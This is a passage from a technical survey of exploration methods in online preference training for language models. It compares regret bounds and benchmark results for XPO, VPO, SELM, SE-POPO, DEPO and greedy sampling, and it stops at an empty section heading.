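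VPO switches between optimism and pessimism by changing the sign of one term. Mei and colleagues add $\alpha\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\log\pi(y\mid x)]$ to the DPO loss for online learning and subtract it for a fixed dataset. The expectation is over a calibration policy, the one whose average reward they fix at zero. If this policy produces reference responses and the term is added, the loss is essentially XPO's. If it produces the dataset's preferred responses and the term is subtracted, the result is DPO plus a fine-tuning term, as in RPO. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, DPO's accuracy fell significantly after 1,000 training steps, while that of the pessimistic version of VPO remained steady.

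The guarantees for VPO and SELM are weaker than XPO's at small $\beta$. Mei and colleagues assume that rewards are linear in $d$ features and prove a regret bound of order

$$e^{2C + C/\beta}\sqrt{\kappa\, d\,T},$$

where $C$ limits the size of the reward parameters and $\kappa$ is the largest ratio of the calibration policy to the reference policy. With $C = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the exponential factor is about 163,000, and the number of comparisons grows with its square. VPO draws both responses from the current policy, so the dependence on $1/\beta$ may reflect a real weakness as well as the method of proof.

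In a later version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues added a theorem proved with Xie and colleagues' technique. It assumes a limit on the log-ratios $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ themselves, and the regret bound grows exponentially with that limit. The optimal policy's log-ratios are differences in reward divided by $\beta$, up to a constant for each prompt, so the bound implicitly depends exponentially on $1/\beta$. The theorem also covers a different algorithm from the one they ran. In the experiments, SELM generated one new response per prompt, ranked it with the two already in the dataset, and kept the best and worst. It also replaced the reference policy with the newly trained policy after each round.

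All three groups compared their language models with iterative DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0. The table gives length-adjusted win rates after the third round.

| Algorithm | Starting model | With exploration term | Iterative DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPO | Llama-3-8B after supervised fine-tuning | 29.35% | 27.33% |
| VPO | Zephyr-7B after supervised fine-tuning | 22.15% | 22.19% |
| SELM | Zephyr-7B after supervised fine-tuning | 24.25% | 22.19% |
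| SELM | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 34.67% | 33.17% |

Three of the four comparisons favor exploration, which is mildly encouraging, but implementation details or chance could explain the gains. VPO and SELM have nearly identical losses, used the same starting model, dataset and small labelling model, and were compared with the same DPO baseline, trained by Zhang and colleagues. The two methods' final scores still differ by 2.1 points, which is as large as any gain in the table. SELM was also no better than iterative DPO on Zephyr after the first two rounds.

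Zhang and colleagues tried four values of $\alpha$ and chose among them by average reward on held-out prompts. On Zephyr, they found that $\alpha = 0.0001$ gave very similar behavior to iterative DPO, and they chose 0.001. For Llama, they chose 0.0001. The largest value in the XPO experiment was a tenth of the Llama value.

None of these language-model tests measured a saving in labels. The closest was a head-to-head comparison in which SELM beat an iterative DPO model trained on twice as much data, with both starting from Zephyr. But the DPO model seems to have gained little from the extra data, since its AlpacaEval score rose only from 22.12% after the second round to 22.19% after the third. SELM's advantage may therefore reflect the final quality it can reach more than how many comparisons it needs to match DPO.

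Mei and colleagues measured regret directly in simulations with 10 or 50 possible responses, averaged over 50 runs. With a well-chosen $\alpha$, VPO had slightly more regret than the method without exploration in the first 100 rounds and less in the long run. This is expected, because VPO uses early comparisons to test uncertain responses. They set $\beta$ to 1 in one simulation and 5 in the other. These large values keep the optimal policy close to the reference policy, so the simulations don't test small values of $\beta$, where exploration matters most.

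VPO showed a similar pattern when used to train a small PaLM 2 model to summarize Reddit posts, with a larger PaLM 2 model as the annotator. Its win rate against the starting model fluctuated more than online DPO's but eventually became higher. In head-to-head comparisons with online DPO, the stronger of two exploration settings did better.

### Bonuses that depend on the data

XPO's exploration term gives every reference response the same weight, regardless of how many comparisons of similar responses the model has seen. The DPO loss is supposed to correct for this, since optimism about a well-tested response soon conflicts with the labels. This works in the theorem, which assumes that the learner finds the exact minimum and draws its pairs as prescribed. With a few large batches and a tiny $\alpha$, there is less reason to expect the term to direct exploration toward what is uncertain.

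*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) addresses this mismatch. It points out that earlier bonuses often come from averages over the current policy's responses, while practical online DPO learns mainly from past comparisons with limited coverage. Its algorithm, DEPO, computes the bonus from those past comparisons. It represents responses as feature vectors and gives a larger bonus to directions in feature space that the comparisons have rarely tested. The bonus resembles the uncertainty penalty in Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic estimate, with the sign reversed. In the three-response example used earlier for pessimism, a bonus of two standard errors would be 0.32 for response B, which had 194 comparisons with A, and 2.3 for response C, which had four, so the next labels would go mainly to C.

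DEPO's regret bound depends on which directions the collected data cover, so it can be tighter than a worst-case bound when the comparisons are informative. The paper reports improvements over strong online baselines across several benchmarks and rounds of training. How well the bonus works should depend on the features, because two responses can have similar vectors and still differ in a way that people care about. Other researchers have proved guarantees for online sampling without a bonus.

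## When one response nearly always wins: SE-POPO and the choice of opponent

XPO compares each new response with one from the reference policy. Once the new policy wins nearly every time, the labels reveal little about which of its responses is best. This causes the exponential factor in XPO's guarantee, and Xie and colleagues left open whether an efficient online algorithm could avoid it. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such an algorithm, SE-POPO, which replaces the opponent with a better one as training goes on.

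### Why one-sided comparisons carry little information

Suppose a weak response has reward 0 and two better ones have rewards 6 and 8. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the better ones beat the weak one 99.75% and 99.97% of the time. When the two better ones are compared with each other, the one with reward 8 wins 88% of the time.

Three direct comparisons are enough to tell the two good responses apart, since a majority of three labels favors the better one with 96% probability. Comparing each with the weak response instead takes far more labels, because the good responses rarely lose to it. About 1,900 comparisons for each good response, or 3,800 labels in total, are needed for the better one to have fewer losses with 95% probability. Over that many comparisons, the response with reward 6 loses about 4.7 times on average and the response with reward 8 about 0.6 times. If annotators choose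 at random 2% of the time, this indirect method needs about 28,000 labels, while three direct comparisons still suffice.

The general rule follows from the slope of the sigmoid. For a small error in an estimated winning probability,

$$\text{error in reward} \;\approx\; \frac{\text{error in winning probability}}{\sigma'(\text{reward gap})}, \qquad \sigma'(z) = \sigma(z)\big(1-\sigma(z)\big).$$

When two responses have equal rewards, the slope of the preference probability with respect to the reward gap is 0.25, so an error of 0.0001 in the probability means an error of 0.0004 in reward. At a gap of 8, the slope is 0.0003, and the same probability error means an error of 0.3 in reward. Earlier proofs convert probability errors into reward errors at the widest possible gap, which multiplies them by about $e^{R_{\max}}$.

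Chen and colleagues give the example of questions with a unique correct solution. Many of those questions no longer need comparisons, but wide gaps between responses also occur elsewhere, because a coherent reply to almost any prompt beats a garbled one nearly every time.

### An opponent that improves in stages

SE-POPO runs a simpler algorithm, POPO, several times. POPO keeps one policy, $\pi_{\text{sam}}$, as a fixed opponent. In each round it draws one response from the current policy and one from the opponent, gets a label, and chooses the next policy by minimizing

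$$-\sum_{s\le t}\log\sigma\big(h_\pi(x_s,y_{w,s}) - h_\pi(x_s,y_{l,s})\big) \;-\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi_{\text{sam}}}\Big[\sigma\big(h_\pi(x,y)-h_\pi(x,y')\big)\Big],$$

where $h_\pi$ is again $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The first part is the DPO loss. The second is a bonus for policies that would often beat the opponent if their own implicit rewards were correct.

XPO's bonus grows with a response's implied reward, while POPO's grows with its estimated chance of beating the opponent. Raising a response's estimated lead from 6 to 8 adds 2 to its reward but only 0.002 to its chance of winning. POPO's bonus therefore barely increases when the estimated reward rises for a response that already seems very likely to win.

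After $T$ rounds, POPO returns a policy chosen at random from those it has produced, and SE-POPO uses that policy as the opponent in the next run. The first opponent is the reference policy, and the number of runs is $R_{\max}$ rounded up.

Chen and colleagues justify this with a lemma that converts winning probabilities into rewards. Let $y^\star$ be the best response to a prompt, $y$ the learner's response and $y'$ the opponent's. If $y$ leads $y'$ by at most 1 in reward, then

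$$r(y^\star) - r(y) \;\le\; 20\,R_{\max}\,\big[P(y^\star\succ y') - P(y\succ y')\big].$$

The proof is elementary. If $y$'s reward exceeds the opponent's by at most 1, $y$ beats the opponent no more than 73% of the time. If $y^\star$ beats the opponent more than 80% of the time, the two probabilities differ by at least 0.05. The right-hand side is then at least $R_{\max}$, which no shortfall can exceed. The same argument works if $y$ wins less than 45% of the time, because $y^\star$ always wins at least half the time. In the remaining cases, both responses have rewards close to the opponent's, where the sigmoid is steep.

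The lemma doesn't apply when $y$ leads the opponent by more than 1, but then the learner has already improved on the opponent by more than one unit. Suppose the reference policy's responses can be 8 units worse than the best. With high probability, each run brings the opponent at least one unit closer to the best, until it is within one unit after seven runs. No response can then lead the opponent by more than 1, so the lemma covers every case, and the eighth run finds a nearly optimal policy.

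In the example with rewards 0, 6 and 8, the first run only needs to establish that both good responses beat the weak one. The policy it returns mostly gives good responses, so the second run can compare those two with each other.

### What the guarantee covers

Chen and colleagues prove that SE-POPO comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy, measured in plain reward, after a number of comparisons of order

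$$n \;\approx\; \frac{d\,R_{\max}^7\,\log|\mathcal{R}|}{\varepsilon^2},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the class of reward models and $d$ is a number of features. Each run contributes $R_{\max}^6$, and there are about $R_{\max}$ runs. XPO's bound has $e^{4R_{\max}}$ where SE-POPO's has $R_{\max}^7$.

| Reward range | XPO's factor, $e^{4R_{\max}}$ | SE-POPO's factor, $R_{\max}^7$ |
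|---|---|---|
| 5 | 490 million | 78,000 |
| 10 | $2.4\times10^{17}$ | 10 million |

SE-POPO's factor is about 6,000 times smaller at a range of 5 and 24 billion times smaller at a range of 10. These ratios don't carry over directly to the number of labels, because XPO's bound multiplies its factor by coverability, SE-POPO's multiplies its factor by $d$, and both leave out constants. But at a wide enough range, XPO's exponential factor outweighs any fixed difference in these other terms.

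The number $d$ comes from a strong assumption. Besides the Bradley-Terry model, the theorem assumes that winning probabilities are linear in $d$ known features of the prompt and both responses:

$$P(y\succ y'\mid x) = \theta^\top\phi(x,y,y').$$

The linear models earlier in the theory assumed a linear reward, so the winning probability is a sigmoid of a linear function and usually not linear itself. Giving each pair of responses its own feature can fit any table of probabilities, but 100 responses would need 4,950 features. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues replace $d$ with a more general measure of how well errors on past pairs predict errors on new ones. They don't calculate this measure for linear rewards, where it might itself grow with the reward range. If it grew exponentially, the advantage over XPO could disappear.

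The theorem also requires $\beta$ to shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{T}$, which is 0.01 for $T = 10{,}000$ comparisons. The best policy's KL divergence from the reference policy must also be bounded.

### The version that ran on a language model

POPO's bonus depends on responses from the policy in training, so each update requires generating new ones, though not labelling them. Chen and colleagues had four A100 processors and found this too slow. They also tried reweighting existing responses, which performed very poorly. In the end they dropped the part of the bonus that involves the learner's responses and kept

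$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{sam}}}\big[\sigma(-h_\pi(x,y'))\big].$$

Like XPO's term, this lowers the probability of the opponent's responses, but the sigmoid limits the gain from doing so. They prove that the shorter bonus differs from the full one by at most $\beta/2$ times the KL divergence between the policy that maximizes the estimated reward and the reference policy. The guarantee therefore still holds if $\beta$ is tiny. The experiments used $\beta = 0.1$, and at that value this bound exceeds 1 once the divergence passes 20. It is then uninformative, because both bonuses lie between 0 and 1 and so can't differ by more than 1.

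The tests started from a supervised fine-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and ran for three rounds, with a reward model as the simulated annotator. SE-POPO, XPO and iterative DPO all drew both responses from the current policy. The comparison therefore tests the new bonus but not the staged opponent, although the stages are what remove the exponential factor in the theorem. These are the results after the third round:

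| Measure | Iterative DPO | XPO | SE-POPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate on held-out prompts, judged by the training annotator | 72.37% | 73.01% | 73.33% |
| Win rate on AlpacaEval prompts, judged by the training annotator | 91.30% | 91.80% | 92.42% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, adjusted for length | 36.10% | 38.23% | 40.12% |
| MT-Bench score | 8.28 | 8.21 | 8.39 |
| Average response length on AlpacaEval | 2,257 | 2,346 | 2,358 |

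SE-POPO came first on all four measures of quality. Its largest lead, four points on AlpacaEval 2.0, is weaker evidence because Chen and colleagues chose $\alpha$ by its performance on AlpacaEval. They tuned XPO the same way, but DPO has no such setting. Xie and colleagues thought a change of random seed could shift scores on this benchmark by about as much.

Chen and colleagues give little weight to public benchmarks, arguing that the people who judge a deployed model are usually similar to those who labelled its training data. By that reasoning, the held-out prompts are the better test, and SE-POPO leads DPO by only one point on them. After two rounds SE-POPO had reached 68.24%, well below DPO's final 72.37%. If it improved steadily during the third round, it matched DPO's final result with about 6% fewer comparisons.

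Length may account for part of that, since SE-POPO's responses were 4% longer than DPO's and the held-out win rate does not adjust for length. Chen and colleagues explain that lowering the probability of existing responses tends to favor longer ones. They expect the full bonus to counteract this, because the part they dropped favors shorter responses.

A separate test by Chen and colleagues did vary the opponent. They ran iterative DPO twice, once with both responses from the current policy and once with one of them from the initial model. After the second round, the two policies had almost the same win rate against the initial model, 86.95% for the one trained only on current responses and 86.83% for the other. After the third, the policy trained only on current responses was ahead, by 91.24% to 89.44%. The direction of this difference agrees with the theory. Chen and colleagues conclude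 that a policy trained against the initial model stops improving once it reliably beats that model, but a rise from 86.83% to 89.44% looks more like slower progress than none.

### Two ways to choose the wrong pairs

Xie and colleagues warn against drawing both responses from the current policy, and Chen and colleagues warn against drawing one from a weak reference policy. Li and Yan (2025) prove in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that either choice can fail for an exponentially long time.

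Their example for the current policy uses VPO, which measures optimism relative to a fixed calibration policy. A prompt has one good response with reward 1 and two bad ones with reward 0. The reference policy produces each a third of the time, and the calibration policy produces the good one more than half the time. Until a comparison includes the good response, the data are consistent with it having the lowest possible reward. VPO assigns it that reward because it chooses the reward estimate with the largest predicted improvement over the calibration policy, which produces the good response most often. The next policy then produces the good response with probability at most $1/(2+e^{R_{\max}/\beta})$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward allowed. Both responses in the next pair are almost certainly bad, and comparing them gives no information about the good one.

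With probability at least 16%, every policy after the first has a $J_\beta$ at least ½ below the optimum until round $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}/2$, which is about 11,000 when $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$. Drawing one response in each pair from the calibration policy would solve the problem quickly, because most pairs would then include the good response.

XPO does this with the reference policy, and Li and Yan's other example shows what can go wrong. The example has a weak response with reward 0 and two good ones with rewards $R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}-2$. For $R_{\max} = 8$, these are the rewards 0, 6 and 8 from before. The reference policy gives each good response with probability $1/\kappa$ and otherwise gives the weak one. As long as the opponent always gives the weak response and always loses, the optimistic estimate assigns both good responses the maximum reward, and the learner gives each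 half the time.

Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 1/64, the learner stays at least 0.01 short of the optimum for $\kappa$ or $e^{R_{\max}}/2$ rounds, whichever is smaller. For $R_{\max} = 8$ and a large $\kappa$, that is about 1,500 rounds. The probability and the shortfall are lower bounds that hold for every $\beta$ up to 1, so a particular case can be much worse. At $\beta = 0.1$ the shortfall is about 0.93, and if the reference policy almost never gives a good response, the chance of 1,500 wins in a row is about 12%.

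Comparing against a fixed weak opponent therefore does create an exponential dependence on the reward range, though it may be much milder than the one in XPO's guarantee. The lower bound grows like $e^{R_{\max}}$, while the guarantee grows like $e^{4R_{\max}}$, which is about 80 trillion at a range of 8.

Li and Yan's own algorithm pairs a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and measures optimism relative to the latest policy instead of a fixed one. Its opponent thus improves every round, where SE-POPO's improves once per run. Suppose that whenever people strongly prefer one response to another, the reference policy gives the preferred one at least $1/\kappa$ times the probability of the other. For large $T$, the regret is then at most of order

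$$\kappa^{\beta}\,T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)},$$

times a polynomial in the number of responses, the reward range and $\log T$. Reaching accuracy $\varepsilon$ takes a number of comparisons that grows like $1/\varepsilon^{2+\beta}$. For $\beta = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this is only 1.6 times as many as $1/\varepsilon^2$ would give. A reference policy with $\kappa$ of a million multiplies the number by about 18.

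Li and Yan conjecture that removing the exponential factors unavoidably leads to a slower rate in $T$. SE-POPO's $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate doesn't contradict this, because its $\beta$ shrinks toward zero as $T$ grows, and at $\beta = 0$ the regret of Li and Yan's algorithm also grows like $\sqrt{T}$.

Their theorem is further from practice than SE-POPO's. It covers a single prompt with a finite list of $A$ responses and treats each response as unrelated to the others. At $\beta = 0$, the number of comparisons in the bound can grow like $A^4$, which is 100 million for 100 responses. The analysis doesn't include a way to generalize between responses, which a language model would need.

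### Choosing pairs for faster optimization

In *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, Shi, Zhou and Du (2024) study how the choice of pairs affects the number of gradient steps DPO needs. They first assume that DPO is given the exact winning probability of every pair, so their rates don't measure how many labels it needs. They consider a finite list of responses, each with a reward between 0 and 1 and its own parameter.

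If DPO draws pairs uniformly, the error in every implied reward difference is at most $0.588^T$ after $T$ steps. With the sampler that Shi, Zhou and Du propose, it is at most $0.611^{2^T-1}$, so the exponent roughly doubles with each step. To guarantee an error below one millionth, uniform sampling takes 27 steps and the new sampler takes five. Shi, Zhou and Du also construct a problem with three responses in which uniform sampling can't achieve the faster kind of convergence.

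The improvement again comes from the slope of the sigmoid. A gradient step corrects an error in reward in proportion to $\sigma'$ at the pair's reward gap, so it corrects widely separated pairs more slowly. The new sampler draws each pair in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\sigma'(z)} = 2 + e^{z} + e^{-z},$$

where $z$ is the pair's current estimated gap. All errors then shrink at nearly the same rate, and a suitable step size removes most of them at once.

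This sampler favors one-sided pairs, which SE-POPO tries to avoid. The recommendations differ because the case for the sampler assumes exact preference probabilities. Without noise, the small difference between 99.75% and 99.97% is as usable as a large one. The disagreement is slight when rewards span only one unit, because the sampler then gives the widest gap 1.27 times the weight of an even match. At a gap of 8 it would give 750 times the weight, though real labels on those pairs would carry almost no information. For noisy gradients, Shi, Zhou and Du show that the error falls to within 14 times the noise level if that level is below 1/576. They do not prove that uniform sampling does worse in that case.

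In the language model experiments, both responses in some pairs come from the current policy. In the other pairs, one response comes from a distribution that exaggerates how the current policy differs from the reference policy, and the other comes from a distribution halfway between the two. Combining the two models' scores for each next token approximates both distributions. Under the theory's formula, pairs of the second kind should have made up about 96% of the total on one dataset and 61% on the other, but the experiments used 70% and 100%.

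They trained a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model on 10,000 prompts from Safe-RLHF and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 from the Iterative-Prompt dataset. The table gives test win rates against the reference policy after three rounds, averaged over three training runs.

| Source of the two responses | Safe-RLHF | Iterative-Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the reference policy | 73.3% | 79.0% |
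| Both from the current policy | 78.3% | 83.5% |
| One from each | 78.7% | 82.1% |
| New sampler | 80.7% | 84.4% |

The new sampler's lead over current-policy sampling is fairly clear on Safe-RLHF, but on Iterative-Prompt it is within the variation between runs. The same reward model labelled the training pairs and scored the results. Its label for each pair was the probability that one response beats the other, which is more information than a person gives by picking one, so the result may not carry over to human labels.

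Pairing the current policy with the reference policy did about as well here as using the current policy twice, and it was only slightly worse in Chen and colleagues' test. A possible reason is that, under the Bradley-Terry model, the information a comparison provides about the reward gap is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the first response wins. An opponent that loses 80% of the time yields 64% as much information as an even match, and one that loses 90% of the time yields 36%. The reference policies in these experiments lost about that often, so theory predicts a modest penalty for using them as opponents. The gap may be much wider on some prompts than the average win rate suggests, and an improving opponent should save the most labels on those prompts.

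## Online sampling without an exploration term

Most online preference training uses only on-policy sampling, with no exploration term or specially chosen opponent. This can fail for an exponentially long time on specially constructed problems, but it usually works well in practice. Since late 2024, researchers have proposed two explanations for why it works. One is that the KL penalty keeps the policy random enough to explore on its own. The other is that each batch of comparisons makes the next batch more informative.

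### The measured gap between online and offline training

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) measured the benefit of on-policy sampling without extra annotator labels. An 11-billion-parameter preference model acted as the annotator and relabelled four public datasets covering summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. The offline method fitted a 770-million-parameter policy directly to these comparisons. The online method first fitted a second preference model to the same comparisons, then used it to label new pairs written by the policy during training. Both methods used the same loss, which is similar to DPO's.

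At equal KL divergence from the starting model, the online policies generally won more often than the offline ones, and their best results were higher on all four datasets. The advantage was larger on summarization and helpfulness than on the other two. Tang and colleagues tried many settings for the offline method and only one for the online method, so poor tuning of the offline method probably does not explain the gap.

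To find the cause, they saved every labelled pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and trained a new policy on them offline. This policy was trained on the same responses and labels as the online one, but on three of the four datasets it did little better than ordinary offline training. Neither better coverage nor the preference model's labels can therefore explain the whole gap. The order of the data also matters, although a small amount of shuffling did no harm.

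Offline training barely improved the starting model even when the responses were high-quality, with the finished online policy writing both responses in every pair. Datasets worked better when the starting model had written at least one response in each pair. The gap between online and offline training narrowed only slowly with larger policies of 3 billion and 11 billion parameters.

How much the order of the training data matters depends partly on the loss. When Tang and colleagues trained the policy to imitate the winner of each pair, shuffled online data worked about as well as online training. These experiments used T5 models that were already dated in 2024. On-policy training also did better in later tests on Llama 3, but it received more labels in those tests.

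### Why regret can grow like log T

As in offline training, an error of size $e$ in the fitted reward costs only about $e^2/\beta$ in $J_\beta$. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, were the first to use this to prove that the number of samples can grow like $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$. Their method has no exploration term and collects labels in just two stages:

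1. The reference policy writes both responses in each of $m$ pairs. Developers fit a reward model to the labels and compute its optimal policy.
2. That policy writes both responses in each of $n$ further pairs. Developers fit the final reward model to all the labels.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the stages need

$$m \approx e^{R_{\max}}\,\frac{D^2\log|\mathcal{R}|}{\beta^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad n \approx e^{R_{\max}}\,\frac{\log|\mathcal{R}|}{\beta\,\varepsilon}$$

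comparisons, where $\mathcal{R}$ is the class of reward models. $D^2$ measures the reference policy's coverage. It is the largest possible ratio between the squared reward error on any one response and the average squared error on the reference policy's responses.

The first stage only has to bring the reward error below about $\beta$ on every response. Because the policy depends on the reward divided by $\beta$, the intermediate policy then gives each response at least $e^{-4}$, or about 1/55, of its probability under the optimal policy. The second batch therefore covers the optimal policy well, regardless of the reference policy's coverage.

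Poor coverage thus adds to the number of comparisons instead of multiplying it. With $\beta = 0.1$, $D^2 = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, each stage needs 10,000 comparisons, ignoring the factors they share. If coverage multiplied the second stage's count, that stage alone would need a million. In a simulation with five possible responses, splitting the labels evenly between the stages gave a much smaller shortfall than collecting them all from the reference policy.

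The same idea applies when the policy changes after every round. Suppose the reward error after $t$ rounds is about $1/\sqrt{t}$. If the shortfall were proportional to the error, the total over $T$ rounds would be about $2\sqrt{T}$, or 200 for $T = 10{,}000$. If it is proportional to the squared error, the total is $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots$, which grows like $\log T$ and is about 10 for the same $T$. Dividing by $\beta = 0.1$ raises this to about 100.

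*Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound of this kind:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) \;\lesssim\; \frac{d\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|\,T)}{\beta}.$$

Here $d$ is the eluder dimension, which is roughly the number of times a learner that has fitted all earlier data can still mispredict new data. For linear rewards it is about the number of features. The theorem has no coverage condition, but the learner observes numerical rewards instead of comparisons, and the algorithm is optimistic.

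The proof uses optimism because the squared error that determines the shortfall is averaged over the responses of a policy somewhere between the learner's and the optimal one, and the learner has no data from that policy. If the reward estimate is optimistic, Zhao and colleagues can replace this average with one over the learner's own responses, where new data soon reduce the error.

*Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that this rate is nearly the best possible for a single prompt with $K$ unrelated responses and observed rewards. Up to smaller logarithmic factors, the paper's optimistic algorithm has regret of at most $K\log^2 T/\beta$, and no algorithm can guarantee less than the order of $K\log T/\beta$. With weak regularization, the best possible regret is about $\sqrt{KT}$ and does not depend on $\beta$. Apart from logarithms,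 the two rates are equal at $\beta = \sqrt{K/T}$, which is 0.1 for 100 responses and 10,000 rounds.

### Greedy sampling

Wu and colleagues use an online algorithm without optimism. In each round, it draws one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy, fits a reward model to all the labels so far, and uses the closed-form solution for that reward as the next policy. Theorists call this greedy sampling because the learner uses its reward estimate without adding a bonus or a penalty, though the policy itself is still random.

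The analysis rests on a short lemma. If the estimated reward $f$ lies between 0 and 1, its optimal policy satisfies

$$\frac{\pi_f(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \frac{e^{f(x,y)/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{f(x,y')/\beta}\big]}.$$

Both the numerator and the denominator lie between 1 and $e^{1/\beta}$, so every policy that could be optimal is within a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ of the reference policy. Neither the reference policy nor any policy the learner tries can neglect an important response by more than a limited factor. Where Zhao and colleagues needed optimism to move the error onto the learner's own responses, Wu and colleagues accept this factor instead:

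$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) \;\lesssim\; e^{1/\beta}\,d\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|\,T/\delta).$$

The extra factor is only 2.7 at $\beta = 1$, but it is about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. If $d$ is 10 and the logarithm is 20, the bound at $\beta = 0.1$ is 4.4 million. The shortfall in any one round is at most 2, so the bound is uninformative until more than two million rounds have passed. At $\beta = 0.01$ the factor is about $3\times10^{43}$, which makes the bound uninformative for any feasible experiment.

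The theorem is therefore consistent with Xie and colleagues' lower bound, under which online DPO can fail for $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds. Both bounds are exponential in $1/\beta$. Greedy sampling eventually has logarithmic regret, but at small $\beta$ a good response may take a very long time to appear. The exponents differ by a factor of eight, so how long it takes remains very uncertain.

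The wait also depends on the reference policy. As with online DPO, it is short at any $\beta$ if the reference policy already gives good responses about 1% of the time. This may be true of much ordinary preference training, where the starting model can already produce good answers.

Wu and colleagues prove the same rate in $T$ for a general preference model, where earlier work obtained only $\sqrt{T}$. Their setting also applies the KL penalty to the policy's opponent, so the lemma limits which opponents matter. Huang and colleagues prove their impossibility result for general preferences in a setting without such a penalty.

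Wu and colleagues' simulations used six responses and $\beta = 1$. Greedy sampling had slightly more regret than optimistic methods, but its regret grew similarly over time. At that value of $\beta$ the lemma's factor is 2.7, so the simulations don't test the cases in which exploration should matter.

Two later papers clarify when greedy sampling is enough. The first, *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026), assumes that the probability of one response beating another is a sigmoid of a bilinear function of their features. This allows cyclic preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The method draws one response greedily and the other from a policy chosen for good coverage. Its regret bound grows like the smaller of $(\log T)^2/\beta$ and $\sqrt{T}$, but the logarithmic bound also grows like $d^4$, where $d$ is the number of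 features.

*When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) proves that under sufficiently strong regularization, greedy sampling has regret polynomial in $\log T$, with no explicit dependence on the eluder dimension. Guarantees for optimistic algorithms usually do depend on it, so greedy sampling can have the better bound. As the regularization strength $\beta$ falls and the policy concentrates on fewer responses, algorithms with an exploration term gain the advantage.

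Andrew Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, gives a useful contrast. He studies tasks with about $H$ steps and $K$ combinations of situation and action, where the learner can try any action in any situation it chooses. Up to logarithms, and unless the required accuracy is very low, the necessary number of samples is

$$n \approx \frac{K H^3}{\varepsilon\,\max\{\varepsilon,\beta\}}.$$

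The sample complexity changes from $1/\varepsilon^2$ to $1/\varepsilon$ once $\varepsilon$ falls below $\beta$, as in the single-step offline problems. Earlier guarantees with a $1/\varepsilon$ rate grew as $H^5$.

Liu's bound holds however rarely the reference policy takes the best action, and it has no factor exponential in $1/\beta$. The learner can request any action, so it doesn't have to wait for a rare one. With a language model, someone would first have to find the rare response. The setting also differs from preference training because rewards are known and each sample shows only which situation follows an action. In simulations of a small problem with $H = 40$, the measured shortfall stayed within a factor of 3.6 of the predicted rate for sample sizes from 100 to 30 million per combination.

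### Finding only the best response

Regret in $J_\beta$ counts every error in the policy's probabilities, including errors among poor responses. In *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, Kang (2026) uses a simpler measure, the reward lost by always choosing the response that the fitted reward ranks first, and calls it temperature-zero regret. This measure is better suited to a reward model that will pick the best of several candidates than to a policy that people will sample from directly.

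Ranking responses correctly can take far fewer labels than measuring their rewards. After 100 comparisons between two responses whose rewards differ by 1, the estimated difference has a standard error of about 0.23. But the chance that the worse response has won at least half of the comparisons is less than one in 100,000, and it falls exponentially with more comparisons.

Kang proves that the expected total temperature-zero regret of greedy online training stays below a constant, however many rounds it runs. For offline training on pairs from the reference policy, he proves that the number of comparisons needed grows like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Both results require that, for every reward function in the fitted class, the best response to each prompt beats all the others by at least a fixed margin. The class must also contain the true reward and satisfy a compactness condition.

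Under these assumptions, a reward function either ranks the right response first on essentially every prompt or loses at least a fixed amount of reward on average. Any function that gets the ranking wrong also fits the comparisons worse by at least a fixed amount. The chance that such a function still fits the data best shrinks exponentially as comparisons accumulate, so the expected mistakes add up to a finite total.

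In Kang's online bound, that total grows at least as fast as $e^{8B/\beta}$, where $B$ is the largest absolute reward after subtracting the reference policy's average on each prompt. With $B = \tfrac12$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about $2\times10^{17}$. The offline bound has no such factor, but it depends on how clearly pairs from the reference policy distinguish right from wrong rewards. If the best response is rare, the pairs distinguish them poorly and the bound is large.

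The margin condition is also hard for a flexible class of models to meet. A class that contains a constant reward function fails it, because that function ties all responses. Kang points out that the class in his simulations fails for this reason, although the true reward has a clear margin. Those simulations used six responses, 200 rounds and values of $\beta$ between 0.33 and 1. Temperature-zero regret per round fell to almost zero well before round 100. With a fixed dataset of up to 1,000 comparisons, an exponential curve fitted the decline better than a $1/n$ curve. The exponential curve explained 88% of the variation in the logarithm of regret, and the $1/n$ curve explained 66%.

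### How each batch improves the next

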